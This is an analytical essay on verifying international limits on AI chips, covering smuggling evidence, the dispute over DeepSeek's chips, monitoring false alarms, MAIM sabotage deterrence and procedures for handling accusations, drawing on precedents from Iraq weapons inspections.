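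Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, as Epoch AI says, but two countries' records of the same trade often differ for ordinary reasons. Importers usually record where goods were made, and exporters record where they think the goods are going. If a server made in Malaysia is resold to China through Hong Kong, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Comparing this gap with the one for unrestricted electronics would show how much of it is normal.

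Purchase records are stronger evidence, though they cover far fewer chips. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutions in China had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

Even a proven case of smuggling would not show that China was hiding compute from an agreement. Smugglers break American export law, but reselling the chips is legal in China, and the Chinese government may not know who has them. If China joined an agreement and declared every chip it knew about, it could still leave out hundreds of thousands. Iraq's government may have lost track of its old chemical munitions in a similar way.

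### The claims about DeepSeek

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among the ways to check an agreement, but rate all three as having "unclear effectiveness". They mainly worry that accomplices will stay silent or lie well. Claims can also mislead when a sincere insider is wrong or an outsider repeats a number without knowing where it came from. The argument over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shows how hard such claims are to settle.

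In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the American export rules of the time. The model was so good for its cost that many people doubted the account. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC, without offering evidence, that as he understood it DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not discuss them because of the export controls.

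Later that month the research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000, but it counted all of Nvidia's "Hopper" chips and warned that this was different from having 50,000 H100s. The Hopper family includes the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China. Wang's number may have been a garbled version of the same estimate, though nobody has shown this. If it was, most of the supposed violation came from mistaking other Hopper chips for H100s.

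In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies. Nvidia replied that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements can be true, because a company may own chips it did not use for a particular model. Both sides also had an interest in the answer, since the US government was defending its export controls and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China.

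In a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek said it had trained its R1 model on 512 H800s, and it acknowledged in the supplementary material that it also owned A100s, an older restricted chip. Owning A100s does not prove smuggling either, because Chinese companies could buy them legally until the autumn of 2022. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this. Even if the report was right, it would not confirm the earlier claim about H100s.

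None of these statements includes a full inventory of DeepSeek's chips. It remains unclear how many H100s the company had in January 2025 and how it got them. A visit to one data centre would not settle this, because the claim was about all the chips the company owned or could use.

### When a monitoring check fails

An agreement could also put monitoring equipment inside declared data centres. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would copy the data passing between AI chips, so that inspectors could compare it with what the operator said the chips were doing. In some designs, inspectors would receive only a short digital fingerprint of the data, to protect the operator's secrets. They would later choose a sample of fingerprints and ask the operator to produce data that matched them.

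If the fingerprints do not match, the operator may have altered the data to conceal a forbidden training run. But a cosmic ray may instead have flipped a single bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. The failed check looks the same whatever the cause. The fingerprints are designed to change completely if even one bit of the data changes, so inspectors cannot tell from a mismatch how large the discrepancy is, whereas a laboratory that finds a chemical in soil can measure how much is there.

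Rare faults become common when there are many checks. If inspectors make a million checks a day at an honest data centre and one in a million fails by accident, they will see about one failure a day. A cheating operator who caused one extra failure every ten days would raise the annual total from about 365 to about 402. Chance often moves the total by about 20 either way, so even a full year of records would be only suggestive. A single failure would be almost no evidence, because it is only 1.1 times as likely with cheating as without it.

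Inspectors therefore need to learn what ordinary faults look like by running the equipment for a long time in data centres where they know nobody is cheating. They could then recognise a batch of faulty devices, or a burst of errors after a software update. They could also put two devices from different suppliers on the same cable. If only one reports a mismatch, a fault is the more likely explanation.

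Baker and colleagues found that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, so there is no record of how often they would fail at an honest site. Such a record would be much easier to compile before an agreement starts, because afterwards an operator under suspicion would have a reason to call every failure normal, and its accuser would have a reason to disagree.

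## How a false accusation could break a limit on AI chips

As of early December 2026, no agreement limits the AI chips that states may hold. The nearest thing is a commitment to government talks on AI safety, which came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Since there is no case of a chip limit failing, any account of how a false accusation could break one has to rely on proposals, argument and analogies with weapons.

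### How the accused and the accuser might respond

The most detailed draft of a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and monitors every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

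Suppose the coalition wrongly accuses a government of hiding a cluster and makes it give up some of its declared chips. The government is then punished without having gained anything from cheating, so by the compliance condition it has less reason to stay honest. Iraq had much the same problem under sanctions in the late 1990s. Leaving the agreement would not help the government much either, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large clusters before it left. The rule is sensibly meant to stop a state from joining, building up its chips and walking out, but a wrongly punished state might lose less by starting to hide chips than by leaving.

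The draft's timetable could cause false alarms. Each party must find, list and consolidate all its covered clusters within 120 days, but Scher and colleagues expect registering the smallest ones, with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, to take about two years. An honest government could therefore be in technical breach for more than a year and a half. A suspicious rival could claim that the government had tried to hide each cluster found late.

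The accuser might also leave the agreement. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American government that believed China was cheating would therefore think it had to act quickly. In 2019 the United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. American allies accepted that accusation, but a government that believes a false accusation has the same reason to withdraw.

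A state that breaks out of a chip limit already has the chips, whereas one that leaves a missile treaty still has to build the missiles. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed its training limit in under three hours. If a false accusation led one state to prepare to break out, its rival would have real preparations to worry about. If the rival then made its own, the accusation would seem to have been right.

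False alarms can also weaken an agreement even if every party stays in it. After several searches find nothing, officials will hesitate to spend money and risk goodwill on another, even one that would find a real violation. The Yinhe affair also made it easier for China to dismiss another accusation. The draft would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year on a party's territory. The electricity screen that Parshall examined could flag about 3,700 American buildings, and inspecting them all at that rate would take 185 years. A party that was cheating could make innocent sites look suspicious until its rival had used up the year's inspections.

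### Deterrence by sabotage

A false alarm could end an agreement most quickly if it led someone to attack a data centre. In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy that relies on the threat of such attacks. They expect that if a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, starting with covert interference and going as far as missile strikes. Knowing this, each state should hold back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, in which each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead act first, based on its own judgement of what a rival is about to do.

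That judgement could easily be wrong. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly concludes that China is racing towards superintelligence, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States activates its sabotage plans, China retaliates, and the conflict escalates.

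Arnold's example is realistic because both projects would require the same purchases. Wang himself had made the unconfirmed claim about DeepSeek's H100s. Arnold also points out that chips are an incomplete measure of progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much. Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to follow. Each side might then strike early because it expects the other to.

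High stakes make a false accusation more dangerous because they lower the confidence a government needs before it attacks. If it thinks that missing a real bid for dominance would be 99 times as bad as an unwarranted attack, it would minimize expected harm by attacking once it is more than 1% sure that the bid is real.

The rule gives a higher threshold if sabotage achieves little. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft agreement, argues that sabotage would mostly cause delays. Developers could restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. A government that expects to gain only a few months from an attack should demand much better evidence before launching one.

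Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. States already spy on each other's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks. In their view, MAIM would make this less dangerous by adding inspections, continuing talks and responses that start mild and escalate. Their main example of something worth disrupting is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help, which is a much narrower target than a stockpile of chips.

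Hendrycks and Khoja are right that removing the word MAIM from the debate would not remove the danger. Their escalation ladder would also make a first mistake less harmful, because a small act of sabotage gives both sides a chance to stop. The ladder helps less with deciding who is guilty. They write that if a rival protects its AI projects against attack and refuses demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But an innocent state under threat of sabotage would also want to protect its data centres, and would worry that inspectors were choosing targets. American officials made a similar mistake when they treated Saddam's obstruction of inspectors as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

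They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, no country has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. This uncertainty may restrain a state that is tempted to attack, but a state that wants to avoid retaliation needs to know what is allowed. They expect continuing dialogue to make the lines clearer.

MIRI points out that the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. It suggests setting the threshold for sabotage earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

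The Chinese cloud service in Arnold's example would cross such a line. But if both governments had agreed to declare their large clusters, China could register the service before buying the chips. Washington would then have to check whether the chips were on the register, which is much easier than working out what China intended to do with them.

### Who may inspect, and who decides

The main proposals handle a suspicion differently.

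| | Draft agreement | Layered checks | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an inquiry | A party's concern, or "credible information" for an inspection | An ambiguous result from any check | Findings by auditors and monitoring equipment |
| Who judges | The United States and China, by consensus | The verifier, perhaps helped by a standing commission | Each government, using its own auditors |
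| How the accused can respond | Explain within 5 days and, if called on, admit inspectors within 24 hours | Answer questions, then accept closer checks | Keep its licensed data centres open to the other side |

Under the draft agreement, an accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The council can order a challenge inspection only if all its members agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a formal finding that it had broken the agreement.

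However, any party may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes, without the council's prior approval if there is "credible evidence" that a state is developing superintelligence or imminently intends to. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the council reviews them. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser who found an illegal training run would not have to prove its purpose.

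The draft sets short deadlines, which are meant to encourage states to wait for a ruling before acting. But if China vetoed an inspection of a suspected site, the United States would be authorised to destroy the site but not to inspect it. Negotiators could fix this by letting an inspection go ahead unless both members of the council objected. The draft's inspections are modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

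Baker and colleagues, who propose the layered checks, give more thought to what should happen when the evidence is unclear. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts, as some arms control treaties have done. It could then investigate the site or company more closely, such as by inspecting more chips or interviewing more staff. After that, it could ask for more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of some clusters, or impose part of a penalty.

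The early steps are well designed for false alarms, because each one burdens the accused party more than the last but also gives it another chance to clear up the problem. Partial penalties are harder to defend. Baker and colleagues include them to deter a party from hiding one large violation among many ambiguous ones, but a party with faulty equipment could produce the same pattern and would then face the penalties too.

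Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres, and each country's auditors can inspect the other's centres. The project's forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan.

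They assume that the other side has hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips and is using them to train the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that the other side would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, neither government has to accuse the other over a small gap in the count, because the gap would not be very dangerous even if the missing chips were being used this way. Iraq was never given this kind of tolerance, even when the gap was 550 mustard shells.

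Finding 98.5% of the chips would be difficult in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all its AI computing power. The permitted gap of 1.5% would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the search found every legally imported and Chinese-made chip, it would also have to find about 95% of the smuggled ones. If their owners didn't come forward, an honest Chinese government would have a much larger gap than the plan allows.

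The planners call for an agreement that would work even if neither side trusted the other. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that both sides would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Resolving a dispute over a false alarm would depend on these same things. An auditor can establish that 200 chips are missing from a hall, but somebody still has to decide whether that is a clerical error or the start of a secret project.

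### What could protect an innocent party

Some false alarms would be easier to settle if the parties agreed in advance how often equipment fails by accident. In the earlier example, a data centre's checks fail by accident about 365 times a year. Negotiators could agree to treat up to 422 failures as normal. Among 1,000 data centres that follow the rules, chance alone would push only one or two over that number in a year. But a cheat who caused about 37 extra failures would stay at or below that number roughly 85% of the time. Two thresholds would therefore work better, a low one that leads to a question and a higher one that leads to a visit.

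The parties would need to measure these rates before the agreement began. They could start cheaply by testing equipment at sites where everyone knows nobody is cheating. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, argues more generally that research and state policy now could reduce the costs and security concerns of verifying a later agreement. The monitoring itself may also be affordable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, put the extra cost at perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

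Good records would protect an innocent party as well. Under the draft agreement, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and a party must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. These rules would prevent a repeat of Iraq's mistake in 1991, when it destroyed its weapons without witnesses. Parties would also benefit from an amnesty for chips discovered late. Saddam's officials feared that each new admission would lead to more accusations. A government that finds an unregistered cluster in a university basement should be able to report it without that fear.

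The draft would also have states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Honest insiders would need this protection, but Curveball wanted asylum too. An agreement could grant protection before investigators check the story, so that whistleblowers could stay whether or not their accusations are believed.

A joint technical body could do much of this checking. In the draft, such a body collects declarations, coordinates inspections and passes all its information unfiltered to the United States and China, which also run their own verification efforts. Sharing the raw evidence would let the accused country's experts look for innocent explanations. It could also lead to double counting, because the body and an American agency might both conclude that a site was suspicious based on the same faulty sensor. Each should have to state which evidence it used.

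Its independence would also be limited, because the two powers would pay for it, appoint and dismiss its head, and be able to veto its decisions. Even if it established that an accusation was false, it couldn't make a powerful government accept the finding. In March 2003, Vice President Cheney rejected the findings of a much more independent agency.

Inspections have to protect secrets, or innocent states will refuse them. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a party guilty if it refuses to cooperate. That presumption is reasonable only if cooperating is safe. Under the draft, both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. For checks on how chips are used, Baker and colleagues suggest a computer that both sides trust, which would examine the data and report only whether the use complies. If that did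 not settle the matter, the accused could let the computer reveal a little more.

Some false accusations are easier to disprove than others. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a large data centre can see what it is. If the suspect building is really a cold store, its owner can show inspectors around without revealing much. Kumchang-ri was this easier kind of case, because the tunnels were empty. If the building is a military data centre that does not run AI, a visit will confirm that it is full of computers, and inspectors will have to learn something about what those computers do to clear the site.

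Agreements should also provide a way to close a case. If the council in the draft finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or order a party to give up chips. The draft doesn't provide for a finding of compliance, or for compensation to the owner of a data centre destroyed by mistake. A country accused of hiding chips would want to know, as Hussein Kamil did, when its file would be closed. A simple rule would be that after an agreed inspection finds nothing, nobody may repeat the accusation without new evidence from a different source.

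### Would careful procedures help a cheat?

Every extra step gives a guilty party more time to train a model or move its chips. How much this matters depends on the size of the hidden cluster. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It gives the time different clusters would need to reach that limit, and the last column extends those figures to a run 100 times larger.

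| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach the limit | Time to reach 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |

A complaint followed by an inspection would take at least six days under the draft's deadlines, plus the time the council spent deliberating. A cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the limit several times over while the accused was still preparing its explanation. But the limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in 2024, took about three times as much computing as the limit allows. In a week, the same cluster would get only about 6% of the way to a run 100 times the limit. Clusters of 100,000 chips would leave much less time, but intelligence agencies would probably find clusters that large without a lengthy inquiry.

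These times would shrink as algorithms improve. In the past, better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms, though this may not stop all progress. A cheat could also run a copy of an existing model instead of training a new one. In 2025 the draft said that existing models did not obviously pose much danger in this way, but models have improved a great deal since then.

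A delay also lets the accused move the evidence. A thousand H100s come in 125 eight-chip servers, which would fit in a lorry or two. The draft sensibly allows officials to watch a site during the 24 hours before an inspection and to search people and vehicles as they leave. This would work only if the officials arrived before the accused knew about the suspicion. It might therefore be better to watch the site before asking for an explanation, although that would be less polite to the accused.

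In urgent cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that the accused switch off some or all of its declared clusters during an investigation. This would stop a suspected violation at a known site and, unlike a missile strike, would be easy to reverse if the suspicion was wrong. But it would not stop a hidden cluster, it would be expensive, and an accuser could abuse it to slow down a rival. Requiring the accuser to switch off a matching share of its own chips would discourage frivolous demands.

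Careful procedures take time, but for small and medium-sized clusters, a delay of a week or two is worth accepting to avoid a mistaken attack. An accuser who says there is no time for them should be able to say how many hidden chips it suspects and what those chips could do before inspectors arrive.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Chips are easier to count than chemical weapons, because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print these chips' finest features. Baker and colleagues add that chips are better to count than the other ingredients of AI, because algorithms and data take up almost no space and electricity has too many other uses.

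The count of chips becomes less reliable after they leave the factory. An accusation against a state may really concern a smuggler or a firm that its government knows nothing about. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments should have to report violations on their territory, and that a failure to report could indicate complicity. But a government might also fail to report a violation because it didn't know about it.

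Chips also differ from weapons in what a discovery proves. A shell filled with mustard gas has no lawful use in a country that has promised to give up chemical weapons, but an AI chip looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Finding an undeclared cluster would prove that somebody had broken the registration rules, but it would not reveal what the chips had been used for. Harack expects that regulating mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons will be even more difficult politically.

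Chips also keep little trace of past work. Chemists could still find the remains of sarin in a bomb crater at Birjinni after four years, but an operator can erase the records of a training run in minutes. This helps a guilty party hide a violation, but it may also leave an innocent one unable to prove what its chips were doing months earlier. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data needed for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a model. To protect users' privacy, they suggest keeping the data for a short time, perhaps only days. An operator that followed this advice would have no records to show if an accusation came a month later, so it might want to keep sealed records for longer.

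A hundred thousand AI chips that went missing in 2025 will matter less by 2032, unless better algorithms let them do much more. Chips usually stay in service for only a few years, and newer ones do the same work with less electricity. An agreement could reflect this by giving missing chips less weight each year and eventually writing them off, which UN inspectors never did for Iraq's missing shells.
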